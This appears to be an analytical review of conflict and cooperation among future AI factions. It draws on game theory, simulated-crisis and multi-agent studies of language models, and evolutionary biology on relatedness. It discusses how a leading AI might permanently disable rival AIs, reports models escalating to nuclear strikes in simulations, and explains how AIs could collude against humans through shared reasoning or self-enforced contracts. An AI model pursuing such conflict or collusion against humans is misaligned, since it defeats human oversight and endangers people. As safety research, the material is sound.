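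Safe Pareto improvements can also be hard to find. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They give efficient methods for deciding in some cases whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but prove that the problem is NP-hard in others, so no known method solves every large case quickly. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that early mistakes by AIs or humans could still make this impossible.

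### How much would factions spend on arms?

Factions can also improve their position by building up their strength. In economists' standard model of a contest, *n* equal factions compete for a prize worth *V*. Each decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Nobody gets their money back. In equilibrium, each faction spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together they spend

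*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two factions competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected net gain is 50 − 25 = 25. If they agreed to spend 5 each, each could expect 45. But either could then raise its spending to 17, which would increase its chance of winning to 77% and its expected net gain to about 60.

| Factions | Each spends | Total spending | Each can expect, after spending |
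|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two factions together waste half the prize, and five waste four fifths of it. Each faction spends less as the number of factions grows, but total spending rises. If the five formed two equal blocs that each acted as one, total spending would fall back to half the prize.

This assumes that each faction cares only about its own result. If two factions each value their own result plus *s* times the other's, as in the earlier bargaining example, their total spending is 50 × (1 − *s*). They spend nothing if their goals are identical, 25 if their goals are partly shared (*s* = 0.5), 50 if their goals are unrelated and 100 if their goals are exactly opposed. The model supports the claim that AIs with more divergent goals will arm more heavily. Copies of the same AI still spend 50 if each wants the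 prize only for itself (*s* = 0).

The model leaves out deals to limit arms, and it includes weapons only as a way of winning. Weapons can also deter an attack, and how many a side needs for that depends on how easy it is to attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. As attacking gets easier, they become worse off up to a point, then better off again. A technology that helps attackers therefore does not necessarily make AI factions worse off.

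### When could one AI defeat the others?

A lead in an arms race might let one AI eliminate its rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, treat this as a question of timing. The leading AI needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second AI starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

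Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind the leader, and preparing an attack takes 6 days and a defence 3. Counting from when the leader becomes powerful, it can attack on day 6, and it wins easily because the second AI can't have a defence ready before day 63. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI's defence is ready on day 18, before the leader can attack on day 30, and both survive. The time AIs take to become powerful makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both.

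Several powers can persist if they develop at about the same time and defences take much less time to prepare than attacks. If defences take longer to prepare, the leader wins however small its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defences will quite likely take longer in cyberwarfare, at least at first, because an attacker has to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. Defenders may catch up as both sides invest more and fewer weaknesses remain.

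More rivals make total victory harder. If the leader has a 92% chance of defeating each of four rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all four is about 72%. If all four run the same software, one flaw could disable them together, and the leader's chance of defeating them all stays close to 92%. Varied designs would therefore protect the rivals even if they had the same goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect variety to make it harder for one AI to disable the rest, but they point out that a varied group of AIs might be harder to align.

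An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, because a rival might strike while the AI is still preparing its own attack. Uncertainty about relative strength therefore discourages war in this model, whereas in Fearon's it can cause war. The models differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's AIs can't bargain. AIs that can make deals benefit from knowing how strong everyone is, but when they can't, the leader's doubt about its own lead may be the only thing that stops it from attacking.

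One reader of *The Polarity Problem* objected that AIs might be able to make agreements they could not break. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had assumed otherwise because the weaker AI gains nothing from concessions if the leader can take them and attack anyway. Their reasoning is persuasive for early systems that can't prove they will keep their promises, but much less so for the AIs Kokotajlo has in mind, which can bind themselves by changing their own code. The same reader expected the leader to have an even greater advantage in more realistic models, because it could use its extra information and resources for more than a single attack.

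### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave in international crises by putting them in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. In each run, the same model controlled all eight nations, although some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks and disarmament to nuclear strikes.

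All five models Rivera and colleagues tested built up their armed forces, even when the simulation began without conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of those of a version of GPT-4 not trained for safety or to follow instructions. These models are now very old, and the study had no groups of different models, so we can't tell whether copies of the same model arm less than different models do. But the results show that copies will arm against each other when they represent nations with conflicting aims.

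Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models and did include mixed pairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

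At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Payne gave the models eight options for making concessions, but they never chose any of them. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats, but their opponents backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time. This pattern resembles a demand game in which neither player will settle for the smaller share.

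Payne didn't test whether mixed pairs escalated more than same-model pairs, but the published figures allow a rough comparison. The 95% rate of nuclear use means 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Nuclear weapons were therefore used in all 18 mixed games and two of the three same-model games. This is very weak evidence that mixing models increases escalation, because even if pairing made no difference, the one game without nuclear use would have a one in seven chance of being a same-model game.

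The other same-model games reached the nuclear level, Gemini against itself on the first turn and Claude against itself on the fourth. The Claude game ended on the seventh turn, one of the quickest endings in the tournament. Payne notes that the two Claudes had high credibility with each other, and thinks this encouraged both to escalate. If so, each copy's trust that the other meant what it said contributed to the escalation, even though such trust should help copies make peace.

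Deadlines seem to have mattered more than whether the opponent was a copy. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its peaceful game against itself was open-ended. Some of Payne's scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation, such as one with the warning "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that Payne ran every game in English, although earlier research had found that a model's expressed values can change with the language of the prompt. So we shouldn't read the 95% as a forecast of what these models would do with real weapons.

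Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a much simpler experiment with clearer results. Models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, with payoffs ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a single attack ended the game. Chupilkin tested four models in four conditions, with 20 games for each combination.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
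| three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| two agents who can send messages, unknown number of rounds | 43% |

Some of the extra wars with three agents happen simply because more agents might attack. But that hardly explains why Claude Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to wars in 30% of games with three agents. Having more rivals seems to have made it more suspicious.

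Allowing messages reduced wars, apparently because knowing they could talk made some agents willing to wait. The content of the messages was probably not the reason, since agents couldn't read them until the next round and 33 of the 34 wars in that condition began in round one. Agents that got past the first round sometimes invented their own safeguards. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a round in advance, an informal, unenforced version of the commitments described above.

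Chupilkin reports results for each model separately and describes no games between different models. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, while 96% of GPT-5's games across all four conditions ended in war. GPT-5 often reasoned that attacking avoided the worst outcome, and didn't conclude that an opponent like itself would reason the same way. Games between GPT-5 and Sonnet would probably end in war most of the time, because one attacker is enough to start a war. In a population divided equally between the two models, about three quarters of random pairs would include a GPT-5, compared with half of the pairs if each model met only its own copies. Mixing peaceful and aggressive AIs could therefore cause more wars even if none of the AIs behaved differently.

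## Do mixed groups of language-model agents cooperate less than single-model groups?

Mixing models exposes peaceful ones to aggressive ones. It could also reduce cooperation if models treat unfamiliar partners worse than they treat copies of themselves. Replacing the most aggressive model would help with the first problem, while the second might disappear if models didn't know which model they were dealing with.

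A fair test therefore uses the same game throughout and has each model play both copies of itself and other models, once with the players' identities hidden and once with them disclosed. With identities hidden, any effect of mixing comes from the models' habits and their reactions to each other's moves. If disclosure changes the result, the models are responding to that information. As in the pricing experiments, the right baseline for a mixed group is the average of the single-model groups, since almost any mixture will cooperate less than a group made up only of its most cooperative model. Most experiments do only part of this, so answering the question requires combining results from several of them.

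### Habits differ more than abilities

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. In games that test cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate in about 37% of one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models' scores varied much less for coordinating with a partner (0.62 to 0.85) and for competitiveness (0.28 to 0.38).

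A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or generation, but rates also changed a lot over time within each developer's models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Cooperation could therefore vary about as much within a group of models from one lineage as within a group from several developers.

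The two extremes are not directly comparable because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine leading models that played only against simple programmed strategies, with one trial per pairing. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that also played against each other. Opponents matter because many models copy what their partner does. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time or less in both cases. Opus 4.6 would probably have scored far below 71.5% if it had played against models like GPT-5 Nano.

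One uncooperative partner can greatly reduce cooperation among models that respond in this way. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger ones (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) always cooperated with copies of themselves and kept cooperating with each other. The small Llama-3-8B nearly always defected, and cooperation collapsed whenever a larger model played it. So Llama-3-70B kept cooperating with another developer's models but not with a smaller model from its own developer.

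These models answered without any reasoning and seem to have reacted to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Their complete cooperation disappeared when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave the same moves neutral names. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much newer models will cooperate, but it does show that having the same developer is different from having the same habit.

A single model can produce both cooperative and aggressive strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write strategies of each kind for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the basic prompt, the cooperative strategies cooperated in nearly every round against each other, but in only 37% of rounds against the aggressive ones.

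When players share a goal completely, mixing different models seems to do little harm beyond averaging their abilities. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports tests with Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own. Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 on average with copies of itself, and o4-mini scored 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored in between. Older game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning usually did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The Hanabi evidence is preliminary and covers one pair of models, but it suggests that language models adapt to unfamiliar partners better than those programs did.

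### One player can decide the outcome

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared single-model and mixed groups in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have left. Each player's fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round.

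Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 in every round of nearly every game, and groups of six Geminis always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, so groups of six Qwens almost always missed the target. Grok 4.20 contributed much more than its share, so groups of six Groks always reached the target but wasted most of what they had.

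Groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Five Geminis together contribute 100 units, and a Qwen that skips the last round contributes 18, which leaves the pool two units short. Groups made up mostly of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok could make up for the missed contribution because they tended to contribute more than they had to. Adding one Grok to five Qwens was enough for most of those groups to succeed.

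Huynh and colleagues' figures don't suggest that mixing models in itself made failure more likely overall, though the comparison is rough. Mixed groups that included Qwen failed in 323 of 600 games, so they succeeded about 46% of the time. Groups of Qwen alone succeeded 2% of the time, and single-model groups of the other four models succeeded 92% of the time on average. The midpoint of those two rates is 47%, close to the mixed groups' rate, but the match is partly luck because the single-model games covered a wider range of risks. Mixing spread Qwen's harmful behavior across more groups, but it also let other models compensate for it.

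The models reacted to their partners, though not always helpfully. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units in groups of its own copies but only 10.5 when grouped with five Groks, because it could rely on them to fill the pool. Whenever Grok shared a game with another model, the other model ended up richer. A generous AI could rescue a failing group by contributing more, but it would then be in the weakest position in any later fight over what was left.

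### Visible labels can split a group

None of these results shows how models behave when they know their partners are different. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the group the same and changing what its members knew. The researchers put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into two games. The agents had to elect a leader in one game and vote each other out until only a few remained in the other. All the agents succeeded or failed together, and none gained by favouring its own family.

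No factions formed in the 12 experiments where agents couldn't see which model family the others belonged to. The agents still exchanged written messages, so any differences in their writing styles weren't enough to divide them. When agents could see family names, factions formed in all 24 experiments. Half of those experiments used false names, so an agent running on Qwen might appear as a Gemma. The factions matched the names agents saw rather than the models they ran on. Factions also formed when Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the names with colours.

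Groups with visible labels needed 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. This is good evidence that awareness of difference can reduce cooperation even when the members share a goal. The same mixture worked well without labels, so the result does little to show that different models are bad partners. Copies of a single model might also cooperate less if half were labeled red and half blue.

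Consistent with the proposed trade-off, a group divided by developer labels would find it harder to carry out a joint plan against humans, but it would already have the beginnings of rival factions. However, the factions in these experiments had nothing to fight over, so we can't tell whether they would have harmed each other for gain.

### Telling models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their partner, which is more precise than a label that puts the partner inside or outside the group. The models then played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

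When the prompt included no information about similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. When it included a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, doing so 70% of the time, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

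The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. As the score rose, more of them wrote that a similar partner would probably make the same choice, a form of reasoning Hofstadter called superrationality. They rarely mentioned concern for both players' welfare.

Kundu and colleagues express this reasoning as a *similarity equilibrium*. Suppose both players currently follow strategy *s*, and one of them thinks about switching to strategy *t*. Standard game theory assumes that the other player will stay with *s*. Here, the first player expects the other to switch too with probability *b*, which measures how similar they are. The players are in equilibrium if no such switch looks worthwhile:

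*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* × *u*(*t*, *t*) + (1 − *b*) × *u*(*t*, *s*),

where *u*(*x*, *y*) is what a player gets from following *x* while the other follows *y*. If *b* is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If *b* is 1, the players are exact copies and have to choose whatever pays best when both of them do it.

In the version of the game that Kundu and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection can expect

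*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*.

This is less than 2 when *b* is above one half, so both players keep cooperating. Mutual defection is then unstable, because a player who switches to cooperation can expect 2*b*, which is more than 1. The earlier calculation for near-copies gave a higher threshold, three quarters, because it assumed that a partner who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. Here, a partner who doesn't switch repeats its previous choice.

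This reasoning only works if the score predicts how the partner will choose, but some models responded to the score even when it didn't. Kundu and colleagues ran versions in which the score supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was higher. DeepSeek and Gemma identified the scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An AI could exploit such models by advertising a false score.

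Models also tend to overrate how alike they are. When they read another model's answers and explanations and judged how similar the two of them were, they gave high scores on every test, including a very hard exam on which the models' actual answers often differed. Using models from several developers may therefore not prevent collusion, since two models that wrongly think they reason alike may cooperate as readily as two that do, at least until one of them exploits the mistake. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended more on whether models expected their partner to reach the same conclusion than on whether the partner was the same model.

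Similarity was much less effective in games with more than two players. One reason may be that a player has to count on everyone else following its example. If each partner independently follows with probability 0.9, four partners all follow 66% of the time, and nine all follow 39% of the time. A conspiracy of ten factions therefore could not rely on similar reasoning alone unless the factions were almost identical.

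### Playing against a copy

Models that know they face a copy of themselves have not consistently cooperated more, though they might be expected to. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave each model in a pair 10 points per round and let it contribute any number to a pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the two models shared it equally. Each point contributed therefore returned only 0.8 points to the model that contributed it, although the pair as a whole gained.

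Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, models told they were playing themselves contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round than the others. They contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more when both players had instructions to be selfish. A selfish model might have reasoned that its copy would respond in kind, but it is harder to explain why a public-spirited model would distrust its own copy.

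Most of this effect disappeared in a second study, in which Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, didn't ask for reasoning and stopped reminding the models each round whom they faced. For the same two kinds of pair, the differences shrank to less than 0.7 points, and some changed direction. In a third study, each model actually played with three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instructions now contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew this. These studies suggest that a partner's name could change what these models did, but the direction of the change depended on the prompt and the setting.

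Copies of a model that try to cooperate can still fail because they think alike. For example, two identical rescue robots may both search the room on the left and leave the other unsearched. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner was running the same model, then had them play a single round without exchanging messages. They scored each pair from −1 (the worst joint result) through 0 (a Nash equilibrium) to 1 (the best joint result). Copies generally did well when both had to choose the same action, but several small open models scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose different actions.

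Copies playing the 60-or-40 demand game could fail in the same way, by both demanding 60, unless they share a convention for who gets more. Stronger models may be able to avoid the problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the Nash result in nearly every type of two-player game, including most of those that required different choices.

Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the smaller open models in teams. In games with four to six agents and three possible actions, most of these models did worse than the Nash result. All the models received the information about their partners, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that information helped or hurt. But it shows that larger groups of copies can fail to work together even when the agents are told they are copies.

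### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the players the same and changed the rules. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas in every combination of players. In single rounds without special rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

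The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the whole population achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| one round, no agreements | 7% |
| new partners each round, with their records and their past partners' records | 23% |
| new partners each round, with only their own records | 32% |
| the same partners for an unknown number of rounds | 59% |
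| a mediator | 70% |
| contracts | 80% |

A contract changes the payoff of each action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues also used, the players could agree that a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 from its payoff. The defector then keeps only 1 of its 3, less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of nothing. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

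A mediator chooses for any player who lets it. It could promise to cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, and to defect for a player who does so alone. A player can then hand over the decision without being exploited. Mediation did a little worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator even when it would have helped them.

The models had to write the contracts and the mediators' instructions, then vote on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. This gives mixed groups an advantage, because only one member has to propose a workable deal, provided the others recognise it as one. But Tewolde and colleagues averaged games between copies of the same model together with games between different models, so we can't tell from their averages how much mixing itself hurt performance.

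The models cooperated much less when their partners kept changing than when they had regular partners. In theory, a player's record can replace a shared history, because others can punish the player for past defections. But the models made little use of these records, and were less willing to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Giving them more information about partners' histories made the results worse. AI factions that relied on reputation to keep a truce might therefore have trouble whenever a new faction appeared or a developer replaced one model with the next.

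Rules also affect which models spread. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns most. Without special rules, the population's share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%. With contracts, mediation or regular partners, it rose to about 99% or more, because models that cooperated on the right terms earned the most. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar pressure towards bad outcomes when agents in large groups imitate the highest earners. Huynh and colleagues found that the result can also depend on how many agents are competing. Imitation favoured Qwen, which contributed least, when the whole population was a single group of six, but it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk when 30 agents formed many different groups of six. A model that makes its group fail can still do better than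 the group's other members, but in a larger population it also has to compete with members of groups that succeeded.

All these contracts worked because the program running the game enforced them. Two AI factions close to war may have no one to enforce their promises, which is the problem Fearon described.

### What matters most, and for whom

Changing the rules had the largest reliable effect. Contracts took the same six models from almost no cooperation to most of what was possible. Similarity scores sometimes did nearly as well, depending on their source. Scores based on two models' agreement on moral or personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain, while scores based on agreement on the hard exam recovered less than 2%. When the models judged their own similarity from each other's responses to the same exam, they recovered between about 41% and 62%. The models' own habits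 also mattered a great deal, since one persistent defector could ruin a group that would otherwise have succeeded. Whether the agents came from different developers mattered much less, unless labels drew their attention to it.

These experiments therefore give only weak support to the claim that variety makes conflict between AI systems more likely. As in the pricing experiments, nearly all the players had the same kind of goal, either points for themselves or success for the group, so the results provide little evidence about systems with different goals for the future. A mixed group that cooperates well over points might still fight over what to do with the world.

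More cooperation between AI agents is also not always better for people. Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues both warn that the methods they tested could help AI agents collude against others. A contract that penalises undercutting would have helped the firms in the pricing experiments keep prices high, while a contract that penalises attacks might have prevented some of the wars in the crisis simulations. So it matters a great deal who enforces the agreements. A court or mediator under human control could uphold a truce between AI factions and refuse to uphold a pact against humanity. People have no such choice when AI systems cooperate because they reason alike, since that similarity helps them keep either kind of agreement. The advantage of human-run institutions would shrink if AI systems learned to enforce contracts among themselves.

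## What does evolutionary biology show about relatedness and conflict?

Biologists can measure how far two animals' interests overlap, which nobody can yet do for two AI systems. Their measure, relatedness (*r*), is how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings in most animals and 0 for strangers. If similarity reduces conflict, close relatives should fight less than strangers. They often do, but in some species brothers may kill each other, and some enormous, peaceful societies consist of unrelated animals.

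### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. The condition is

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. A gene for helping costs its carrier some offspring, but it can still spread if the recipient is likely enough to carry a copy of it.

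Suppose an animal that helps another has 2 fewer offspring as a result, and the recipient has 3 more. If the recipient is a clone, *rb* is 1 × 3 = 3, which is more than 2, so selection favours helping. For a full sibling, *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so selection would favour helping only if the recipient gained more than 4 offspring. For a stranger, *rb* is 0, so selection favours helping only if the helper gets something in return.

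The same arithmetic applies to harm. Selection favors stealing food if the thief's gain is larger than *r* times the victim's loss. If a theft brings the thief 2 offspring, selection favors stealing from a full sibling as long as the sibling loses fewer than 4, so it can favor quite wasteful theft, where the victim loses more than the thief gains. It favors stealing from a clone only if the clone loses fewer than 2, so it never favors wasteful theft between clones. Relatedness plays the same role as *s* in the earlier bargaining example, where each side valued its own result plus *s* times the other's.

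Clones therefore have little reason for conflict. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* notes that any family group whose members are not clones has some potential for conflict. The cells of a human body are nearly perfect clones, and a skin cell that dies without descendants loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. This cooperation depends on cells copying their genes accurately. Cancer begins when mutations make some cells multiply at the expense of the rest.

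Among animals that are not clones, closer relatives tend to help each other more. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* cites strong evidence from insects, birds and mammals that siblings sacrifice more for each other in species where mothers mate with one male, which makes their offspring full siblings.

### How bees enforce cooperation

Honeybee workers cooperate extremely well, even though they are not close relatives by insect standards. Workers can lay eggs that hatch into males, but while the colony has a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand has active ovaries. Workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay, a behavior biologists call policing.

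Relatedness can explain why it pays. Male bees hatch from unfertilised eggs and have no father, so a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to her brothers, the queen's sons. If the queen mated with *k* males equally, a worker's relatedness to another worker's sons is

0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

The first part comes from the mother the two workers share, and the second from the 1/*k* chance that they also share a father.

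| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to a brother | What pays, on relatedness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | rearing other workers' sons |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no difference |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | eating other workers' eggs |

In an insect colony whose workers have ten different fathers between them, a worker would do best to lay her own eggs and eat those of the other workers. But when all the workers eat each other's eggs, laying is a waste of effort. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) shows that policing can remove the incentive to be selfish altogether, as well as stopping selfish acts.

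In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. The more effectively a species policed worker-laid eggs, the fewer of its workers had active ovaries. Species with higher relatedness among workers had more selfish workers. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, where relatedness among workers was 0.75, policing stopped 41% of worker-laid eggs and 32% of workers had active ovaries. In the honeybee, where relatedness was 0.30, policing stopped 98% of worker-laid eggs and 0.07% of workers had active ovaries.

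Colonies that had lost their queen showed the opposite pattern. Workers in these colonies don't police each other, and fewer of them laid eggs in the species with higher relatedness. Among honeybees, the share of workers with active ovaries rose from 0.07% in colonies with a queen to 36% in colonies without one. Losing the queen changes more than policing, since a colony that can't replace her will soon die and its workers gain little by continuing to work for it. Still, the reversal suggests that relatedness restrains selfishness mainly when there are no other restraints, such as policing.

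Biologists disagree about how much relatedness explains policing. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, surveyed 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that relatedness did not predict whether workers or queens produced the males. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so on relatedness alone they should have let each other breed. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller argue that workers who lay eggs and fight over status do less foraging, so even close relatives gain by stopping them. Wenseleers and Ratnieks give relatedness more weight, because policing was more effective in the less related of their ten species. But the European hornet, in their own data, fits Hammond and Keller's explanation better, because its workers are close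 relatives (relatedness 0.68) and still police 98% of each other's eggs.

### Why strangers may not police each other

The biologist Steven Frank modelled mutual policing in 1995, and Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, set out the model's equations. Each member of a group has a level of competitiveness *z* between 0 and 1. Without policing, its success is

(*z*/*Z*) × (1 − *Z*),

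where *Z* is the group's average competitiveness. The first part is the member's share of the group's resources. The second is how much the group produces, which falls as its members compete harder. Selection settles at *z* = 1 − *r*, so the group produces only a fraction *r* of what it could. Clones waste nothing, full siblings waste half, and strangers compete so hard that they produce nothing.

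Frank then let members police each other, which reduces their own success. If full policing reduces each member's success by 10%, the model's equations imply that full siblings should police fully, raising the group's output from 50% to 90% of its potential. Above a relatedness of 0.9, full policing reduces output more than it helps. Unrelated members don't police at all, because each does better by leaving the policing to others. Policing in this model therefore requires some common interest, but with the same 10% reduction, a relatedness of about 0.11 is enough for full policing.

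Brandvain and Wade add that evolution could take longer to reach these ideal levels than most species survive, and that members who police could meanwhile coexist with members who don't.

AI factions with unrelated goals would have the same trouble finding someone willing to take on the burden of keeping a truce. Unlike genes, they could negotiate over how to share that burden. But policing, like contracts, could also keep the factions cooperating in a plot against humans.

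A study of people gives policing theory some support. Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, compared Switzerland's 26 cantons and found that those with more similar residents spent less on police and, after allowing for that spending, had less crime. But the measure of similarity combined only the canton's population and its share of foreigners, so it may mostly reflect whether a canton is urban or rural. The better evidence is that crime fell on average in cantons that increased police spending between 2005 and 2007, and rose in those that cut it.

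### Why male fig wasps fight

Fig wasps develop inside figs, and in many species the males have no wings. These males mate with the females in their own fig and never leave it. In some of these species, the males have armoured bodies and huge mandibles, and cut off each other's limbs and heads. Hamilton expected less violence in species whose competing males were more closely related.

Stuart West and colleagues tested this in 2001 with 25 species, scoring how severely each male was injured. They estimated relatedness from the proportion of males, since species in which fewer mothers lay eggs in each fig have more closely related young and a smaller proportion of sons. Injury levels were not significantly linked to relatedness, but they fell as the number of females in the fig rose, probably because each mating was then less worth fighting over.

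Competition between relatives can cancel the benefit of helping them. If a male fig wasp spares his brother, the brother mates with females that other males in the same fig would otherwise have mated with. When those males are just as closely related, the family gains nothing. West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that when one related male gains an advantage, an equally related male loses it, on average.

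We can add this to Hamilton's rule by replacing *b* with

*B* − *a*(*B* − *c*),

where *B* is the benefit to the recipient before anyone else loses out, and *a* measures how local the competition is, from 0 (entirely global) to 1 (entirely local). Suppose helping a brother costs 1 and gives him 3, and *r* is 0.5.

| Scale of competition, *a* | Remaining benefit, *b* | *rb* | Does helping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
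| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | it breaks even |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

When competition is entirely local, even helping a clone only breaks even.

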